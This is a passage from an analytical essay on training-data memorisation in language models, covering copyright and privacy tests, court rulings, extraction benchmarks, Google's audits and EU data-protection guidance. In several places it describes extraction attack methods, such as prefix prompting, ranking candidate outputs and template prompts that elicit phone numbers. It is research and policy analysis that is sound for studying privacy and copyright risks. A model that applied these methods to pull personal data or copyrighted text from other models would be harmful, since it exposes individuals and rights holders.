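The original paper calls the number of bits k, which is unrelated to the k in eidetic memorisation. Suppose a model that has never seen a novel would produce a passage from it with probability 10⁻²⁰. With b = 10 bits, the protected model may produce the passage at most 1,024 times as often, or about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. The comparison also accounts for requests to repeat a text, because the reference model will also repeat a poem pasted into the prompt.

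Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy but can handle repeated text very differently. In differential privacy, the limit weakens with every additional copy. Wallace and colleagues consider this a particular problem for copyrighted works, which may appear thousands of times on the web. The most direct reference model for near access-freeness is trained without any example that contains any of the work, so additional copies do not loosen the limit, provided the developer finds them all.

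Training a separate reference model for every work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues therefore propose splitting the data into two parts, training a model on each and combining them so that the result stays close to both. If a work appears in only one part, the model trained on the other part had no access to it and can serve as its reference. They tested this on small photographs, repeating one image many times in the first part and another in the second. Each model memorised the repeated image in its own part, but the combined model was protected against reproducing either.

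Famous novels make this split difficult. Reviews, fan sites and pirated copies spread the same passages across the web, so a random division would put some of them in both parts. Both models could then memorise the passages, and neither would be a valid reference. The developer would first have to find every copy and excerpt and put them in the same part. Near-copies and short quotations make them hard to find, as they already do in deduplication.

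The condition also has a gap that does not depend on copies. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy it and still enable verbatim copying, because the guarantee does not cover a series of prompts. Suppose a user asks for a novel one token at a time, and the reference model gives the correct next token a probability of one in 1,000. With b = 10, the limit is above 1, so the protected model may give the correct token every time and reproduce the whole book, even though each reply satisfies the condition. The guarantee can also fail for a single prompt that draws on a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

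### Why copyright does not reduce to privacy

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) objects to using either method as a legal standard. Both methods treat a model as safe if a protected work had little influence on it. But copyright exists to encourage new works, and authors are supposed to learn from earlier ones. They may use a book's facts and ideas, and in some circumstances its words, as in a parody or a short quotation. A rule that limits influence would therefore forbid uses that copyright law allows.

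It would also permit too much. Suppose a model was trained on work C, which contains passages from novel B, but not on B itself. A test that removes only B's own file would show no dependence on B, although the model could recite those passages. Protected text from famous books often reaches models this way, which resembles OpenAI's point about articles on other websites. The expression still belongs to its author even when the text came from someone else's page.

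Expired copyright is easier to deal with. Elkin-Koren and colleagues accept that a developer could label each work as protected or free and apply the limit only to protected works. This would distinguish the bestseller from the Holmes story even though both have the same count, but the developer would need a reliable record of copyright terms, which the training text does not contain.

Near access-freeness can also reject harmless output. A model that always writes the same original poem copies nobody, but it fails the test if the reference models almost never produce that poem, because the probabilities then differ enormously.

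The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Vyas and colleagues list differences between privacy and copyright, and state that their method cannot rule out infringement in every setting. They offer a way to measure how much a model's output depends on access to a work. The objection is strongest against a court that would treat this measurement as enough to decide whether there was infringement.

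### Whether a model contains a copy

Copyright law could apply to the model itself as well as to its output. If a model contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, downloading the model makes another copy, even if nobody asks for the text. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times in May 2025. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work and lets courts order infringing copies destroyed.

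The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper compare models with a compressed photograph and a word processor. The photograph is a copy although it loses some detail, because the file produces the same picture every time. The word processor contains every letter of *Harry Potter* but no copy of the book, because a user would have to type the whole text.

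They tentatively conclude that courts will probably find that a model contains a copy of a work only if a user can extract the work with little effort. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains the first *Harry Potter* book, since a few words and a fixed procedure produce nearly all of it, but probably not *Sandman Slim*. Where a passage appears only once in thousands of attempts, they think the model holds the ingredients for a copy, which is created when the model generates the text.

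This would make much of the memorised text in *The Da Vinci Code* legally irrelevant unless a better method could reach it. The test's weakness is that a new decoding method could turn a lawful model into an infringing one without changing its parameters. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will change with extraction research, and they would prefer a law that dealt only with output. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Meta and Anthropic, though according to the article he had no clients as of July 2026.

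Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues would separate memorisation from copyright altogether, arguing that models mostly memorise generic, functional or weakly protected material. Lemley and Cooper agree that this is sometimes true. For example, models often memorise the standard copyright notice at the front of a book because the same wording appears in so many other books, and reproducing it would not infringe copyright. But they point to many verbatim copies of creative works, which the argument does not cover.

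### What courts have decided

The table lists the main rulings as Lemley and Cooper describe them. Their article cites sources up to the end of August 2026. GEMA is a German society that manages music rights.

| Case | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, and its reproduction of them infringed copyright; under appeal |
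| Getty Images v Stability AI | High Court of England and Wales, 2025 | Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's images |
| Kadrey v Meta | Federal district court, California, 2025 | Training was fair use, but the authors had given too little evidence of harm to the market |
| Bartz v Anthropic | Federal district court, California, 2025 | Copying books to train language models was fair use |
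| The New York Times v Microsoft and OpenAI | Federal district court, New York, 2025 | The claim that outputs were substantially similar to the newspaper's articles may proceed |

The German and English rulings differ on whether a model can be a copy, but they concerned different models, kinds of material and evidence. The Munich case involved lyrics that had appeared in ChatGPT's output, while the Getty judgment describes weights that do not directly store the pixel values of the training images. Carlini (2025) adds in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that none of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion in the earlier study belonged to Getty.

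The California rulings were about training and did not decide whether memorised text makes a model a copy. No American court had decided that question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Earlier in the Kadrey case, the judge rejected as "nonsensical" a broader claim that the Llama models were unlawful adaptations of the authors' books simply because they could not work without information from those books. The New York ruling allows the newspaper to pursue its claim, but is not a finding that OpenAI infringed its rights.

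The book experiments suggest that authors may have to bring claims about memorisation separately. Llama 3.1 70B memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim* but a good deal of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, whose author is also among the plaintiffs. Members of a class action must share legal and factual issues, and Cooper and colleagues think memorisation claims may not meet that requirement. Similarly, when programmers suing over Copilot cited the 2022 memorisation study by Carlini and others, the court gave it little weight, partly because it did not test their code.

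The number of copies of an image in the training data came up in a case that artists brought against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. The artists relied on the study in which researchers extracted 109 images from Stable Diffusion. DeviantArt replied that the researchers had chosen the most duplicated images in the training data, so it was implausible that the model could reproduce the artists' works. According to the ruling that Carlini quotes, the judge declined to dismiss the claim on that basis because the artists disputed what the study's sample and results implied.

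DeviantArt cited rarity as evidence that there had been no copying, which is almost the reverse of the defence from ubiquity. None of the rulings Lemley and Cooper describe excuses a reproduction because many copies already existed. Wide circulation may even help an author in an American court by making it easier to prove that the developer had access to the work.

The best legal argument from a book's ubiquity may be indirect. American courts can disregard trivial copying, and Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this rule to copies inside a model that are very hard to extract. They reason that users will seldom try 1,000 times to extract text they can get elsewhere, so the other copies give people less reason to use the model for piracy. This argument would not help a developer whose model reproduces the book on request.

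## How the distinction decides which extractions are reported as harmful

Researchers, developers and regulators treat the number of copies differently when deciding which extractions to count. Researchers consider an attack strong if it extracts strings with a low k. Google's model reports give one overall memorisation rate, regardless of the number of copies. European regulators consider both rarity and repetition when judging how likely a model is to reveal personal data, but not when deciding whether the data is personal.

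### A benchmark of doubtful rarity

After the GPT-2 study, researchers needed a shared set of passages for comparing attacks. Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022) provided one for a contest at a 2023 conference on machine learning security. Contestants received 50 tokens of a passage from the Pile and had to recover the next 50 from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo.

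Papers that use the benchmark disagree about how often its passages occur in the training data. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) states that each appears only once. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) likewise call the passages 1-eidetic. But *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that the organisers kept only sequences with at least five copies, and Diwan and colleagues give the same minimum.

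The second account is more credible because it describes how the organisers built the set. They took sequences of 150 tokens, gave GPT-Neo the first 100 and kept the sequences whose last 50 tokens it produced under greedy decoding. They then discarded the first 50 tokens of each sequence, so contestants had a 50-token prompt instead of the original 100.

*Ethicist* (2023) describes the passages as "well-specified", meaning that the Pile contains only one 50-token continuation of each prompt. A reader could easily take "one continuation" to mean "one occurrence", which may explain the confusion, but a passage copied on five pages also meets the condition if all five copies continue in the same way. All the copies of a passage could lie in a single document, which would make it 1-eidetic despite the repetition, but that is unlikely for 15,000 passages.

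If the minimum is five, attacks on supposedly 1-eidetic text have mostly recovered repeated text, which is easier to extract. Their success rates would then be a poor guide to the risk of someone extracting a phone number that appears on only one page. They would also overstate the risk for ordinary repeated text, since the organisers chose passages that GPT-Neo could already complete.

### True and false extractions

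An attacker who does not have the training data must guess which outputs are genuine. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* tested such guesses on 1,000 of the benchmark's passages. For each prompt, the researchers had GPT-Neo generate 20 endings, ranked them by a score and took the top one as the attacker's guess. When they ranked by the model's own probability, the guess was correct for 50.8 per cent of the prompts. The best of ten more elaborate scores reached only 51.0 per cent, and the worst 43.7 per cent.

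The researchers then checked whether a score could separate correct guesses from wrong ones. When they picked one of each at random, the model gave the correct guess the higher probability about 83 per cent of the time. The best single score, which compares the probability of an ending with and without its prompt, reached 88 per cent.

An attacker must still choose between discarding many correct guesses and accepting many wrong ones. Out of 1,000 guesses, about 508 are correct and 492 wrong. A threshold on the model's probability strict enough to accept only 5 per cent of the wrong guesses keeps about 189 correct guesses and 25 wrong ones, and discards more than 300 true extractions. A threshold loose enough to keep 95 per cent of the correct guesses also accepts about 257 wrong ones.

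Someone who extracts a phone number can check it by dialling, but a court usually has to rely on experts. Cooper and colleagues note that litigants now often cite extraction research but do not always consider whether the evidence came from a valid procedure. Lemley and Cooper add that some published studies did not use a valid procedure and may count chance matches as memorisation.

A separate experiment in the same December 2025 study provides better evidence about rare text, as the researchers controlled the repetition. They fine-tuned two models on 14,500 Enron emails plus 2,000 further emails that each contained a phone number. Half of the 2,000 appeared once, and the rest appeared two to five times. The table gives the share of phone numbers they extracted, by how often the email appeared.

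| Model | Once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The rates for a single appearance are surprisingly high, given that Noor and colleagues extracted none of the details they had planted once in the same Llama model. The training settings may explain part of the gap, and so may the counting method. The researchers counted emails, but an employee's phone number can recur in the signatures of other emails. The Enron archive is also public, so both models may have encountered some of the numbers before fine-tuning.

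### What Google's model reports measure

For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google tested a large sample of training passages, spread evenly across its data sources, for discoverable extraction. The test prompted the model with 50 tokens from a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same kind of audit for Google's larger commercial models, and *VaultGemma* follows the Gemma 3 procedure. The reports give a memorisation rate for each model but do not break it down by how many times a passage appears in the training data. Google published such a breakdown in 2022 for PaLM, an earlier language model.

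Comma completed nearly half of the passages with ten or more copies, but its overall rate works out at about 2.1 per cent. A reader could not tell from that overall rate alone whether the model had mostly memorised licences or private letters.

Diwan and colleagues correctly object that a uniform sample consists mostly of passages that a model has little chance of memorising. The sample still reflects repetition, because a passage with 1,000 copies is 1,000 times as likely to enter it as a passage with one. It therefore gives a fair estimate of the average, but the average is the wrong figure for someone who wants to know about the worst cases. The benchmark on which Diwan and colleagues tested VaultGemma has the opposite bias, because its organisers selected passages that another model had memorised.

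An audit that uses only prompts from the training data can also miss what a model reproduces without them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* proposes a score that compares the two:

propensity = f_p / (f_p + f_c)

Here f_c is the amount of copying when the prompt is the start of a training document (the hint), and f_p is the amount when the prompt contains no training text. The amount of copying is how much of a matching training document the output reproduces. A propensity above 0.5 means the model copies more without the hint. For OLMo 3, the amount was 0.009 with the hint and 0.025 with no prompt at all, which gives a propensity of about 0.74. Compared with prompts made of ordinary sentences, the hint increased copying by a factor of 4 to 57 across the models, so those propensities were at most 0.2.

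The score is a ratio, so two models that copy very different amounts can have the same score. The researchers warn that a claim about the risk to a particular document or rights holder would require both underlying figures and an agreed level of acceptable risk.

To find personal data, Google runs the memorised outputs through its Sensitive Data Protection service, which uses broad rules to detect text such as names and addresses. It counts an output as personal if the service flags it at any severity level. Google expects this to overestimate the amount of personal information, but found none in the memorised outputs of the Gemma 3 or Gemini 2 models.

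How reassuring this is depends on how many memorised outputs Google examined. Suppose an audit finds 500 memorised passages and the service flags none as personal. By the rule of three, the share of personal passages could still be as high as 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With only 50 memorised passages, it could be 6 per cent. So when a model memorises less, its developer has less evidence about the kind of text it memorises.

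Diwan and colleagues looked for personal data more directly by sending VaultGemma 200 short prompts, such as a request to continue "Contact number of" followed by a common first name, and checking the outputs against the web. Two outputs contained details of real people. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence of memorisation, because they could not search the training data. A model that combines a common name with the usual format of an organisation's email addresses will sometimes match a real person by chance.

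Neither Google's audit nor the template test records why a detail is private. To apply contextual integrity, researchers would need to know whether a phone number's owner or a harasser put it online, but a detection service can only identify it as a phone number.

### Two European tests for personal data in a model

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which it defines as any information about an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous information, so developers have an interest in showing that a trained model contains no personal data. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, when a model counts as anonymous.

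Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

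Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so an average extraction rate is a poor test of this condition. A model could pass a million random tests and still output one woman's address whenever a user enters her name. Good results also cover only the attacks the developer tried. The EDPB therefore wants authorities to check who ran the tests, when, how and with what results.

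In a footnote, the EDPB lists the "uniqueness of the records" and how it affects the risk of identification among the characteristics of the training data that may matter to this assessment. The list is open-ended, so an authority could also consider repetition. Uniqueness helps to estimate how easily someone could identify a person, but information does not have to be unique to count as personal.

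In July 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced guidance on applying the opinion (CNIL, 2025). *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026) lists both rare and repeated data as warning signs. It gives almost the same reason for each, that a model tends to memorise such data first. It advises developers to remove unusual records or combine them into broader groups, and to delete exact and approximate duplicates.

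The two warnings are compatible because the CNIL uses "rare" to describe people whose characteristics are unusual in the dataset, rather than to mean a low k. In one of its examples, a model predicts lung cancer from patients' locations, habits and medical histories, and few of the patients come from certain areas. An attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of those patients has cancer, without extracting any text. Such a patient would still be unusual if the dataset contained twenty copies of their record, and the copies would add to the risk.

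The warning signs help a developer decide whether to test the model with attacks. In the lung cancer example, rarity alone is enough to require a test. For a large language model trained on unfiltered web data, the CNIL also concludes that a test is required, based on the variety of the sources, the lack of anonymisation and the model's purpose. A model may still have memorised data when none of the signs are present.

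Public availability matters at a later stage, when a developer whose model holds personal data needs a legal basis for using that data. One option is to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB's factors for weighing these interests include whether the data was public and whether people knew it was online. For sensitive data, such as health records, it also repeats a warning that people have not necessarily chosen to publish data just because others can access it. The CNIL similarly expects different safeguards for public data and for confidential medical records.

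The privacy argument for tolerating common text therefore carries limited weight under these rules. An address on 2,000 forum pages is personal data, and under the CNIL's guidance its repetition is a reason to test the model. Its public availability may help the developer justify using it, but not if it was public because harassers had spread it.

### GPT-2's 604 samples under three rules

The choice of rule can substantially change how many of the samples that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 count as harmful. One reviewer might count every sample that contains personal data, another every sample with a low k, and a third every copyrighted sample.

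The categories that most obviously contain personal data are named individuals (46 samples), contact details (32) and usernames (15). If every sample with contact details or a username also names an individual, the total is 46. If the categories don't overlap, the total is 93, or 77 without the 16 business contacts.

The wide European definition could raise the total much further because it also covers public figures, including the people in the news whom the researchers left out of their count. News, technology news, sports news, quotations from Donald Trump, cast lists and pornography contain another 151 entries, many of which probably name someone, so the upper limit for all nine categories is 244.

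Even the figure of 46 is uncertain. The paper also divides the same 604 samples into three groups by how the researchers generated them. These groups contain 25, 18 and 12 samples with named individuals, for a total of 55. One group also has 86 log files, although the main tally gives only 79 across all three.

The reviewer who looks for a low k has far fewer samples to consider. At k = 1, the paper identifies ten random strings, the chat with six usernames and several links from John Podesta's stolen emails. These amount to about a dozen samples if each string came from a different sample, but there may be many more. OpenAI confirmed the samples by checking whether short sequences from each one occurred close together in the training data. This method can wrongly confirm a sample, and it does not count documents.

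The categories cannot fill this gap, because a news item may come from one page or from hundreds. A reviewer would also have to choose a cut-off, which the definition leaves open by design, and decide whether to count the whole sample or only its rarest part.

Copyright is even harder to assess, because no category consists entirely of protected text. The categories most likely to contain it are all three kinds of news, forum and wiki entries, promotional text, source code, and film synopses and casts, which together have 263 entries. But many of the news samples are lists of headlines from a single website, and a headline is usually too short for copyright to protect.

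Some of the code was long enough to matter, such as the 1,450-line file. But the researchers almost never recovered the authorship notice or terms of use along with the code, often because programmers keep them in a separate file. Without them, a reviewer cannot tell whether the author allowed copying, or on what conditions.

| Rule | Samples that clearly count | Possible total | Main gap in the published data |
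|---|---|---|---|
| Names, contact details and usernames | At least 46 | Up to 93 | Overlap between categories |
| Any information about an identifiable person | At least 46 | Up to 244 in nine categories | Whether each news item or list identifies someone |
| Low k, with the limit set at 1 | About 12 | Unknown | Document counts for most samples |
| Protected by copyright | None from the category alone | Up to 263 in the likeliest categories | Author, permission and amount copied |

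The rules also select different samples. The random identifier from a single training document counts only under the rule for low k. A news article that hundreds of sites copied could count under copyright, and under the wide definition of personal data if it names someone. Peter W.'s contact details count as personal data and meet the rule for low k because they appeared on only a few pages, but copyright does not protect a phone number. The online chat could count under all three rules, since it was in one document, contained usernames and may include enough original writing for copyright to apply.

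To settle the numbers, researchers would have to record more about each sample:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Does it contain personal data? | Whom it identifies, whether it concerns their public role, and where and why someone first shared it |
| Is it rare? | The exact string, the number of documents and occurrences, and the rule for counting near-copies |
| Does copyright protect it? | The author, publication date, country and licence, and how much of the original work the model reproduced |
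| Could a user obtain it? | The prompt, the decoding method and the number of attempts |

Outside researchers can seldom supply document counts for commercial models because counting requires access to the training data. A developer could look up the counts during an audit. Researchers could also publish the answers for each sample without the text, so that others could count the overlaps without learning anyone's phone number.
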